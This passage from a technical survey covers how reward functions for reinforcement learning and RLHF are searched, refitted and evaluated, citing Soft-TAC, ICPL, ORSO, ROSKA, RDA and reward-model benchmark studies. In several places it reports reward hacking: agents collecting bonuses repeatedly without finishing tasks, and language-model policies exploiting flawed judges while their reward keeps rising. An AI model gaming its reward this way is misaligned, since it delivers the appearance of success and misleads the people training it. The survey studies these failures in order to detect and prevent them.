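If 30 per cent of labels are wrong, this is 0.4L + 0.6, so the weights that minimise L also minimise it. In practice, judges make more mistakes on close calls, so η varies and some pairs count for more than others. The paper proves that the best weights still stay the same if some reward fits every correct label perfectly and each pair has less than a 50 per cent chance of a wrong label. The proof holds only as α grows without limit, whereas the paper's experiments used α = 1.

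A judge who usually prefers the wrong video in a certain kind of pair would break that condition, as would critics who share a misunderstanding. Soft-TAC can also give correct labels too little influence. If the drawer weights started at a = 20 and b = 10, the reward would rank A below B by 10 points, and the slope would be so close to zero that the refit would barely begin. The starting weights matter because the loss can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from a badly wrong reward.

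#### Results against cross-entropy

The researchers fitted rewards with both losses and trained agents on them. For Lunar Lander, they fitted a weighted sum of the same eight terms to the 148 preferences from the user study. For Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target, and Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward, they fitted neural networks to thousands of comparisons derived from people's ratings.

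| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landing success | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return (higher is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return (higher is better) | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

The difference between the two losses was statistically significant only on Gran Turismo, although it came close on Reacher. On the first three tasks, the rewards learned with either loss did much worse than the benchmark's own reward. Still, on Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC learned rewards without anyone adjusting a weight, and they did about as well as those of the participants who had seen the coefficient and significantly better than those of the participants who hadn't.

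In the first Gran Turismo experiment, the researchers kept every other weight fixed and learned only the weight for progress along the track, using 1,429 comparisons labelled by lap time. The default weight was 1.0. Cross-entropy gave 0.5, because the pairs it couldn't fit cancelled out the influence of the others, while Soft-TAC gave 7.0. In a second experiment, they learned weights for overtaking and collisions from 118 preferences for aggressive or timid driving. Soft-TAC's aggressive and timid agents drove very differently, but the aggressive ones finished no higher than agents trained on the default reward, possibly because collisions and excursions off the track slowed them down.

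### Choosing among new videos

People can also give their preferences to a language model that rewrites the reward function's code. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this in-context preference learning because the model learns from examples in its prompt. This approach saves people's time, but each round of answers requires training new policies.

In each round, the language model writes six working rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The model receives the code for the rewards behind those two, the values of their terms during training, and a description of how the preferred reward has changed from round to round. It then writes six more. Five rounds take 30 training runs.

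Yu and colleagues count the person's effort in pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds of nine comparisons make 45, and choosing among the five winners adds four more, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three baselines that learn a reward model from preferences without a language model, and gave each baseline between 49 and 15,000 comparisons. Most of the tests used a simulated person who always picked the policies with the best and worst benchmark scores. ICPL scored higher than every baseline on seven of the nine Isaac Gym tasks, however many comparisons the baseline received, and all the methods tied on the other two, which were the easiest. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, ICPL scored 13.2, while the best baseline scored 0.32 with 15,000 comparisons.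 Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer answers than the baselines.

Most of that advantage comes from the language model's code. When the same model wrote 30 rewards without feedback, the best one scored 9.5 on the hand task, about 30 times the best baseline. Preferences raised the score to 13.2. The scoring also favours methods that train many policies, because each reported figure is the best of five searches, and each ICPL search keeps the best of 30 policies. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ICPL also led on average scores.

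ICPL performed about as well as Eureka, which was limited to six rewards per round but had access to the benchmark score. The best and worst choices therefore contained nearly as much useful information as a numerical score, which matters for tasks where nobody can write a scoring function.

#### Trials with people

Five volunteers with no experience of the tasks then replaced the simulated person on five of the Isaac Gym tasks. Their choices improved the score by about 18 per cent on average over the version without feedback, compared with 27 per cent for the simulated person. Most of the volunteers' average came from flying a quadcopter, where the score improved by 55 per cent. The improvement was 19 and 13 per cent on two other tasks, and 1 per cent on each of the remaining two.

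Two more volunteers worked on a task with no official score, making a humanoid jump like a real person. Early policies jumped by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. Later ones bent both legs and lowered the upper body first. A clear majority of the 20 evaluators preferred ICPL's jump to one from a search without feedback.

The language model also changed the structure of its rewards during these searches. In running tasks, early versions mainly rewarded forward speed, and later ones added terms for staying upright and moving smoothly. Refitting an early version could have changed the weight on speed, but it could not have added a term for posture.

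### When the right term is missing

Suppose two trajectories both have an opening of 1 and a closeness of 2, but in one of them the arm slams the drawer against its stop. Both have a return of a + 2b, so their returns are equal whatever the weights are. Even if a judge prefers the gentler one every time, the formula gives that preference a probability of one half, and the cross-entropy for the pair stays at 0.69 however long the program runs. To fit this preference, the reward needs a term for the drawer's speed.

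A pair that stays at 0.69 is a useful warning, especially if several people agree on the answer, but it doesn't identify the missing term. A step-by-step record of the two episodes could show that the drawer's speed differs, and a viewer could say that the arm is slamming the drawer. The Lunar Lander study avoided this problem by assuming that its eight terms were enough to describe a good landing.

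Preferences don't reveal some other missing terms. For example, a reward given only for an open drawer may already satisfy every preference, so the refit has nothing to correct. Only a log of the reward terms during training would show that the reward needs a term for an intermediate step.

Language models can overlook a missing term too. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) tested a reviser modelled on Eureka with a reward function that gave feedback only for rare events. The reviser kept changing the weights until the researchers explicitly told it to add a term with more frequent feedback. They also reversed the sign of a collision penalty, so that the agent earned reward for colliding. The reviser again changed only the weights, even after they told it that the code contained errors. A separate language-model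 critic found the mistake by checking each term against its written requirement.

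## When policies must be trained, how can the runs be shortened or shared?

A search that screens its candidates and refits their weights still has to train some policies, because only training can produce a log of reward terms or a video of new behavior. Eureka fully trains a policy on every working candidate, including those that are clearly failing after a few minutes. Each policy also starts from a random network and has to relearn how to reach the handle. A search can save training by stopping weak runs early or by reusing what earlier runs have learned.

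### Training in short slices

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays on several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate reward is a machine. One play trains that reward's policy for a hundredth of a full run, and the payout is the policy's benchmark score. ORSO saves every policy, so training can resume from where it stopped.

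The gambler has to divide the plays between exploration, which means trying machines whose payouts are still uncertain, and exploitation, which means playing the one that has paid best. In a reward search, too much exploration uses up the budget on poor reward functions, while too little can commit the search to one that only looked good at the start.

Early scores can mislead because the policies are still learning. A policy rewarded for tugging at the handle may soon open the drawer some of the time and then stop improving, while one rewarded for gripping the handle first may score lower in the early slices of training and much higher later.

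Suppose three rewards for the drawer task produce these success rates after each slice of their own training:

| Reward | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Slice 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tugging) | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B (gripping first) | 15% | 35% | 55% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| C (holding on) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A greedy search would train a policy on each reward for one slice, then always continue with the reward that has the highest average. It would use the rest of its budget on A and end with a policy that opens the drawer 40 per cent of the time.

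#### Balancing regret

The rule that worked best in ORSO is D3RB (doubling data-driven regret balancing), which Dann, Gentile and Pacchiano published in 2024. A policy's regret is the gap between the best achievable score and its own score, added up over its slices. If the policy keeps improving, the gap shrinks and the total grows more slowly than the number of slices. D3RB estimates the total as d√n, where n is the number of slices a candidate has had and d is a coefficient that starts at the same small value for every candidate.

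At each step, D3RB trains the candidate with the smallest d√n for one more slice. It then tests whether that candidate's d is too small to explain its scores, and doubles d if

average score + d/√n < highest average score of any candidate

The example leaves out the full test's margins for noise in the scores. Here d starts at 0.2, and ties go to the candidate with the fewest slices.

C scores 0 in its first slice. Since 0 + 0.2 is less than A's 0.30, C's d doubles to 0.4, and C waits until A and B have had four slices each. C then scores 0 again, and its d doubles to 0.8. A and B alternate until the thirteenth slice overall, which is A's sixth. A's average is then 0.383 and B's is 0.51. Since 0.383 + 0.082 = 0.465, which is less than 0.51, A's d doubles to 0.4, and B gets the next 19 slices in a row.

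B has received 24 of the first 32 slices, A 6 and C 2. Giving all three rewards 24 slices each would have taken 72. The rule keeps d√n roughly equal across candidates, so doubling a candidate's d cuts its slices to about a quarter of what it would otherwise get.

B overtook A on its third slice, but A kept an equal share for some time because the averages include B's poor start. If B had scored 0 in its first slice, its d would have doubled too, and it would not have received another slice until A had received four. D3RB can therefore return to a candidate that starts slowly, but only after a delay.

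#### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret that ORSO accumulates with D3RB. They assume that one candidate's total score is at least as high as any other's whenever the two have had the same number of slices, and that its average score never falls. If the noise also stays within the test's margins, the best candidate's d never doubles, and no other candidate gets more than one slice ahead of it. Each candidate's regret is then at most a constant multiple of the best candidate's, plus a term for noise.

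The drawer example breaks the assumption because A leads B after one slice. D3RB still found B, but the proof doesn't cover this case, where early scores are misleading. An earlier guarantee from Dann and colleagues applies without the assumption, but it is weaker when the best candidate starts slowly.

#### Results on six tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks, from balancing a pole to turning an object with a robot hand. GPT-4 wrote sets of 4, 8 or 16 reward functions, and the search had a training budget equal to 5, 10 or 15 full runs. The comparison method used a full run for each reward function, so with a budget of five runs it could evaluate only five of the 16.

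At the largest budget, ORSO's average score was 56 per cent higher than the comparison method's. With a budget of ten runs or more, it also beat the benchmark's hand-written rewards, although the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit them.

The full-length search needed up to eight graphics cards in parallel to match the hand-written rewards as quickly as ORSO did on one. Zhang and colleagues estimated these times from the duration of a single training iteration. ORSO saves computation, but a team with eight idle cards might not get its answer any sooner by using it. ORSO could in principle run on several cards too, but Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work.

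Much simpler rules also did substantially better than full-length training. One gave every reward five slices of training and then continued with only the best. Most of the benefit may therefore come from stopping bad runs early, whichever rule is used.

The selection rule mattered more when there were many candidates. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, Zhang and colleagues gave ORSO 48 or 96 rewards and a budget of 15 full training runs. D3RB consistently found a good reward. Greedier rules depended more on luck and on average did no better than the hand-written reward, while rules that explored more left too little training for the good candidates. To check these choices, the researchers trained policies on each of the 96 rewards separately, five times each. The best reward averaged 10.2, and some averaged below 3. Across repeated searches, D3RB's choices included the best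 one.

ORSO also has the language model write a new set of rewards during a search, when one candidate has had a full run's worth of training or all of them have fallen too far behind an earlier best. The model revises the best reward so far to produce half of the set and writes the other half from scratch, in case that reward is a poor starting point. All the new policies start from randomly initialized networks.

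ORSO's main limitation is that it needs a known task reward to score the policy after every slice. A budget of 15 full runs contains 1,500 slices, far too many for a person to watch. For tasks with no formula for success, such as walking with a "nice" gait, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the task reward with a vision-language model or a reward learned from preferences.

### Short runs that look for faults

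A short run can also show what is wrong with a reward, so that a language model can repair it before the full run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment rewards it only at the goal.

Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward with bonuses for intermediate steps, and a policy trains on it for 500 episodes. A program then looks for two warning signs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 per cent, the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 per cent, the bonuses may be too weak. The language model revises the reward using the warning, the code and the training results. After at most three of these diagnostic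 runs, the policy trains for 3,000 episodes on the final reward.

The whole procedure takes up to 4,500 episodes, 50 per cent more than one full run without any revision. Doing a full run before each of three revisions, and another on the final version, would take 12,000.

One common fault was reward flooding, in which the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, as the arm could by holding the drawer handle. The other was code based on a misunderstanding of the information the environment provides.

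On the larger of two key-and-door maps, the success rate was 2.3 per cent without bonuses and 97.6 per cent with revised rewards. On another task, KeyCorridor, it was 31.2 per cent with the first reward the model wrote and 86.7 per cent after revision, though results varied a lot between repetitions. On a map with lava, revision raised the success rate from 38 to 54 per cent, but this was still below the 64 per cent that agents reached without bonuses.

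#### How much the diagnostic run contributes

Besides the diagnostic run, the revised rewards also benefited from revision prompts that described common faults. When Wang and colleagues sent back only the training results, without these descriptions, performance fell sharply. A fixed list of faults, which did not depend on what had happened in training, recovered much of the loss.

They then gave the same list, and the same full description of the environment, to the model that wrote a reward without any diagnostic run. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between the two approaches was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A population of rewards from four calls to the model was also competitive with the same number of training episodes. A designer should therefore put a list of common faults in the first prompt, which requires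 no training, before trying diagnostic runs.

#### Where the warnings failed

The diagnostics failed on two simulated running and hopping tasks. These tasks give a reward at every step and have no definition of success, so even a healthy run shows a high reward and no success. The program wrongly reported that the agent was collecting bonuses without finishing, and the language model revised rewards that didn't have this fault. Replacing the success check with a check on the trend in returns removed these false alarms but didn't reliably improve the policies.

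Chance in training may also explain why diagnostic runs helped less on the continuous-control tasks. On the larger key-and-door map, the standard deviation in success was 47.5 percentage points between different rewards but only 0.3 points between repeated runs on the same reward, so one short run there shows a lot about the reward. Chance and other unexplained variation had a larger effect on the continuous-control tasks, where a poor result from a short run could easily be bad luck.

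A short run also can't reveal a fault that appears later. Wang and colleagues wrote a third check for policies that stop improving, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never ran in the 500-episode runs. Reward A in the drawer example has this fault. The Gran Turismo team accepted the same risk when it shortened its search runs to two days.

### Starting from an earlier policy

In the drawer task, most candidate rewards require the arm to learn the same first steps, such as moving towards the handle. A new policy can avoid relearning these steps by starting from a copy of an earlier policy, which researchers call a warm start.

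The difficulty is that a copied network may adapt badly. If the new reward differs a lot from the old one, the old habits may get in the way. A network that has trained for a long time can also lose plasticity, meaning that it learns new behavior more slowly than a fresh network would. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, therefore start each policy from a blend:

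θ = α θ_best + (1 − α) θ_random

θ_best is the parameters of the best earlier network, θ_random is a set of random starting values, and α is the share of θ_best in the new policy's starting parameters. The new policy starts as an exact copy of the best earlier network at α = 1 and from scratch at α = 0.

The system, ROSKA, chooses α separately for each reward by Bayesian optimisation, the method URDP uses for reward weights. It tries 12 values of α and trains each resulting policy for 200 epochs (rounds of collecting experience and updating the network). It then trains the best policy for each reward for 300 more epochs, and only the best of these for another 2,500.

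#### How much ROSKA saves

Eureka uses 90,000 epochs if it runs five rounds and trains on six rewards per round for 3,000 epochs each. ROSKA uses 80,300, which is 11 per cent fewer, and 57,600 of those (72 per cent) go to choosing α. A shorter version of ROSKA that tries fewer values of α and trains the best candidate for less time needs 50,400 epochs, 44 per cent fewer than Eureka.

| Task | Eureka | Exact copy (α = 1) | Half and half (α = 0.5) | ROSKA | Cheaper ROSKA |
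|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged running | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 10.7 |
| Humanoid running | 7.2 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Turning an object by hand | 9.6 | 21.6 | 15.9 | 24.3 | 13.7 |

Copying the whole policy did worse than starting from scratch on the humanoid task, with widely varying results, but more than doubled the score on the hand task. No fixed share was best on all three tasks, which supports searching for α despite the extra computation. The version that needs less computation matched or beat Eureka on all three with little more than half the training.

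Part of ROSKA's advantage may come from longer training, though, so the scores don't cleanly compare the rewards. Each of Eureka's policies trains for 3,000 epochs. A ROSKA policy that inherits from a winner in every round can have up to 15,000 epochs of training behind it, although each blend dilutes some of that. Huang and colleagues deliberately look for rewards that improve the current policy, not for one that could train any policy from scratch.

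#### Warm starts in RDA

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) combines a simpler warm start with feedback from video. RDA splits an instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind a package and placing both hands on it. GPT-5 writes several rewards, reviews videos of the policies trained on them, and gives each subtask a score and an explanation. It then revises the best reward, and the next policies can start from the best policy so far.

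Lee and colleagues added these parts to Eureka one at a time, on two tasks with three repetitions. To measure alignment, a separate language model rated how well videos of the policy matched the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With a warm start | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| With a warm start and video analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks as well | 0.84 | 1.00 |

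The warm start improved the results slightly, much less than the video analysis did, and the experiment didn't measure whether it reduced the training needed to reach a given score. Warm starts also aren't among the four design choices that clearly helped in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*.

RDA still depends on training many policies. When Lee and colleagues reduced the number of candidates per round from eight to one, success on the same two tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.20. They suggest checking the rewards before training to avoid some wasted runs.

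Video feedback makes the most difference on long tasks. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's average alignment was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower. Eureka's humanoid threw the package to its destination instead of pushing it as instructed. On 12 shorter robot-arm tasks, alignment was much closer, at 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka.

#### What an inherited policy hides

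A warm start makes it harder to judge the new reward, because some of the improvement may come from the extra training alone. Suppose an earlier policy opens the drawer in 60 per cent of episodes, and another half hour of training raises this to 75 per cent with a revised reward but would have raised it to 72 per cent with the old one. The revision then accounts for only 3 of the 15 points gained. The revised reward may even have lost the term for reaching the handle, which could go unnoticed because the inherited policy no longer needs it.

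Conversely, a better reward may look worse at first because the policy has to unlearn old behavior. In RDA's package task, an early policy moved the box to its destination by leaning on it with its torso. It succeeded every time, but its alignment was only 0.30. A policy that inherits this behavior will succeed from the start under almost any later reward, so the success rate can't show whether a revision encourages pushing with the hands. Lee and colleagues could see the improvement because they also measured alignment, which rose to 0.68 over the search.

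Continuing to train the old policy on the old reward for the same length of time would separate the two effects, but it adds one run per round. A check that needs fewer runs is to train one fresh policy on the final reward. If the designer only needs a working policy, neither check may be worth the time. A reward meant for another robot or a later version of the software should pass the second check.

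### Sharing experience between rewards

Policies can also share the experience they collect, because a program can score a recorded step under any candidate reward. *LaRes* (2025) trains several policies from one store of experience. A language model writes a set of rewards, one for each policy, and *LaRes* scores every stored step under all of them.

LaRes keeps the experience from all its policies in a shared store, so if five policies each collect 200,000 steps, each can learn from all one million. When the language model revises a reward, LaRes recomputes that reward's values for the whole store, so the old experience remains useful.

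Sharing experience between runs works only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. Eureka, ORSO and ROSKA all use PPO, which normally discards its experience after each update, so sharing experience would also mean changing the algorithm.

LaRes uses Thompson sampling, another solution to the bandit problem, to choose which policies interact with the environment. This method randomly draws a score for each option from a range of plausible scores based on the results so far, then picks the option with the highest score. An option with few results has a wide range, so it is still picked occasionally. LaRes also rescales revised rewards and limits changes to the networks, because a sudden change in the reward can make a trained policy collapse. It achieved better final performance than strong baselines and needed less experience.

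Like the recordings used for screening, the store contains only what some policy has already done, so the policies still have to explore. A policy that has learned from the others' experience is also no longer an independent test of its own reward.

### Learning the reward during a single run

Preference-based reinforcement learning revises the reward while one policy trains. The policy collects experience, a judge compares pairs of short clips from it, and a program fits a reward model to the judge's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy then trains on the updated reward and collects new clips. This cycle repeats until the run ends, so the search needs only one full run.

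The reward model, usually a neural network, changes many times during the run. Suppose an early version gives 0.9 for touching the handle, and a later one gives 0.3 because the judge has now seen clips in which the drawer moves. The policy's store of experience still contains thousands of steps with the old value. If the policy learned from both old and new values, it would keep treating a touch as nearly the best action. The program therefore relabels the store after each update, replacing every old reward with the current model's value. PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, works this way.

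#### Labels from a language model

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge in PEBBLE with GPT-4o-mini. Each ten-step clip is turned into text, mainly the coordinates of the robot's hand, the object and the target, and GPT-4o-mini judges which clip is better for the task. Each run lasts 500,000 steps and uses up to 2,000 queries in batches of 20, which averages one batch every 5,000 steps.

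Early in training, nearly every clip shows a failure. In one pair from the button-pressing task, the hand drifts upwards in the first clip and backwards in the second, and neither gets near the button. When the language model simply replaced the usual judge, only 58 per cent of the labels were correct and the policy stayed poor throughout. Researchers usually avoid this problem in experiments with a scripted judge that compares the benchmark's own reward for each clip, but a designer with a new task has no such reward.

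Tu and colleagues made two changes. The system has the language model compare each pair of clips twice, reversing their order the second time, and discards the pair if the answers conflict. This removed 34 to 38 per cent of pairs on four tasks. The language model also generates an imagined clip that does better than the preferred one, and the system adds the comparison between these two clips to the training data. The imagined motion may be physically impossible, but that does little harm because only the reward model learns from it.

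With both changes, 65 to 72 per cent of the labels matched the scripted judge's. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the scripted judge always picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good. Across eight Meta-World tasks, the policies did about as well as those trained with the scripted judge, though they learned more slowly on some. On drawer opening and button pressing, they matched policies trained directly on the benchmark's reward. Removing the imagined clips lowered the success rate most.

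#### One run and many labels

If 70 per cent of such labels are right and the errors are random, each label carries at most about 0.12 bits of information, so it takes about eight to match one reliable answer. GPT-4o, a larger model, gave more accurate labels and trained a better policy on the drawer task, but cost about 20 times as much per word.

A person could give better answers, but 2,000 comparisons at 15 seconds each would take more than eight hours, while the training itself would take about 15 minutes at the speeds other teams reported for Meta-World. Asking a person makes more sense when a run takes days, provided someone is available to answer throughout. On a hard task, even thousands of labels can be too few, as they were for the baselines in Yu and colleagues' robot-hand experiments.

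The result is also difficult to reuse, because the policy has learned from a long series of changing rewards and the last one may work only for a policy that already behaves well. As with a warm start, the designer would have to train a fresh policy on the final reward to find out, which makes two full runs instead of one.

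## Do preference tests of a reward model predict the language model trained on it?

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers collect preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As with the drawer, the only direct test of the reward is a full training run.

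The language model is the policy here, and each response it writes to a prompt is a trajectory, usually with a single reward at the end. A learned reward model is a neural network with no readable terms, so code-level feedback is available only when the reward comes from a written rubric of weighted criteria or an automatic checker, such as a program that runs unit tests on generated code.

The usual low-compute test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. This is an order check, and in control tasks a policy can learn nothing from a reward that passes one. Language-model researchers have far more comparisons, though, and several teams have trained sets of policies to find out whether accuracy predicts how well the trained policy performs.

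### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. The original model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored these responses, and its highest-scoring response to each prompt was paired with a randomly drawn lower-scoring one. The copies were then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. In this version of DPO, the model generated no new responses during training, so it took less compute than full reinforcement learning.

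The team then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. After 12,190 votes, the best predictor of the results was the reward model's plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier human preferences from the same site, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weaker subject areas instead of its average. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the votes.

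Four of the nine reward models left the policy no better than before. One of them was Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest.

The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. It comes from nine reward models, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.95, and Frick and colleagues chose accuracy from many possible measures after seeing the votes. They also warn that the result applies to one starting model and one training method.

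### One benchmark, two uses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest. Testing a reward model with eight billion parameters takes about eight minutes.

They first checked the benchmark against best-of-16 sampling, in which a language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. This involves no training, so they could test 113 reward models. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance on seven sets of tasks was 0.87.

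They then trained policies with 17 reward models, using PPO. Every policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Five of the 17 show the pattern:

| How the reward model relates to the policy | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting model, matching prompts | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same starting model, matching prompts | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
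| Same starting model, different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Different starting model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Same starting model, preferences deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but above a score of about 50, higher scores did not predict better policies. The nine well-matched reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.7, and all their policies finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved its policy. Across the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance was about −0.7, because the mismatched ones had some of the highest benchmark scores.

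The mismatch was not even very large, since the Llama-based reward models and the Tulu policy descend from the same base model and differ only in later training. Malik and colleagues found that other accuracy benchmarks had the same problem. They also found that reward models score responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, but they didn't test whether this explains the poor policies.

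A match between the reward model and the policy may matter less for other training methods. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family clearly improved the Llama policy. That experiment used DPO on a fixed set of responses, so the policy had less opportunity to move towards responses that the reward model scored inaccurately.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

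Razin and colleagues proved that training with an accurate reward model can still be slow if its scores for different responses barely differ. Suppose a language model has two possible responses to each prompt, one right and one wrong, and is equally likely to give either at the start. Reward model A scores the right response 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49 on every prompt, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. Reward model B scores the two responses a full point apart but ranks the wrong one higher on one prompt in five, so its accuracy is 80 per cent.

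In a simple policy-gradient method, each step changes a response's logit, the number that determines its probability, by

learning rate × probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

For the right response, the first step under A is proportional to 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. Under B, on a prompt that it ranks correctly, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is 50 times larger. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no sampling noise, training goes like this:

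| Steps | Right responses with A | Right responses with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 52% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 89% | 80% |

Training with B produces a better policy than training with A for about the first 1,600 steps. After that, A produces the better one, because B keeps training the policy to give the wrong response on a fifth of the prompts.

Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, but not for a reward model that already uses its full range of scores on responses the policy rarely writes.

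Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with six reward models whose scores were put on a common scale. Five were ordinary and ranked between 59 and 66 per cent of the policy's own responses correctly. The sixth was artificial, with a perfect ranking but scores squeezed close together. The team measured true improvement with another reward model in place of human judgement. After one pass through the prompts, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The artificial reward model probably accounts for much of the negative correlation, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy is usually harmful.

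The source of the test responses also matters. A reward model trained entirely on the policy's own responses ranked 66 per cent of such responses correctly and 63 per cent of those in a standard dataset. One trained only on the standard dataset ranked 59 per cent of the policy's responses correctly and 76 per cent of the dataset's. A benchmark built from other models' responses would score the second higher, but training a policy with reward models of that kind tended to work poorly and cause reward hacking.

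### The search for a better test

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per pairing, for 156 runs. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the same prompts used for training.

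One reason is that some ranking errors do no harm. Suppose the policy's responses score 0.6 on average, and the reward model gives a bad response 0.3 and a mediocre one 0.2. The order is wrong, but training makes both less likely because both are below average. Shang and colleagues therefore ignore an error if the worse response scores below the policy's current average. Their measure usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the outcome also stayed below 0.4.

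*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, also predicted PPO results only weakly. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its benchmark's scores and PPO results, the highest of the three benchmarks it compared.

#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are judges that write out their reasons before choosing a response, and those reasons can be tested too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward continued to rise.

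RRM-32B made the right choice for a bad reason more often than Qwen3-14B did (in 59 per cent of its correct choices on one benchmark, compared with 40 per cent). In an example from the paper, a judge correctly picks a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but its reason is that the reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

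Lai and colleagues propose counting a reward model's choice as correct only if its reasoning is also sound. Across their seven reward models, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policy's performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. One model, RRM-32B, seems to account for most of that difference. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Checking the reasoning may therefore be most useful for spotting a reward model that will fail badly.

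#### When the more accurate judge loses

A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models that reasoned before judging short stories with ones that gave only a verdict. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size, but they produced the weaker policy in seven of eight matched pairs of training runs. In a separate test, an earlier checkpoint of a reward model, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent.

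These rankings come from a larger judge that also gave only verdicts, so it may have favoured policies trained with verdict-only judges. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from a policy trained that way 42 times, which is close to even. Highly rated policies could also be repetitive, and in one run 94 per cent of the top-rated policy's stories opened with the same line.

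Results from robotics are more encouraging. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models that score videos of simulated robots and the performance of policies trained with them. It measured accuracy by the size of the errors in predicted reward, which reflects how far apart the scores are as well as their order.

### Rubrics and checkers

A rubric splits the judgement into criteria. A judge model decides whether a response meets each one, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets. Like Eureka's log of reward terms, the verdicts show which part of the reward a response did not receive.

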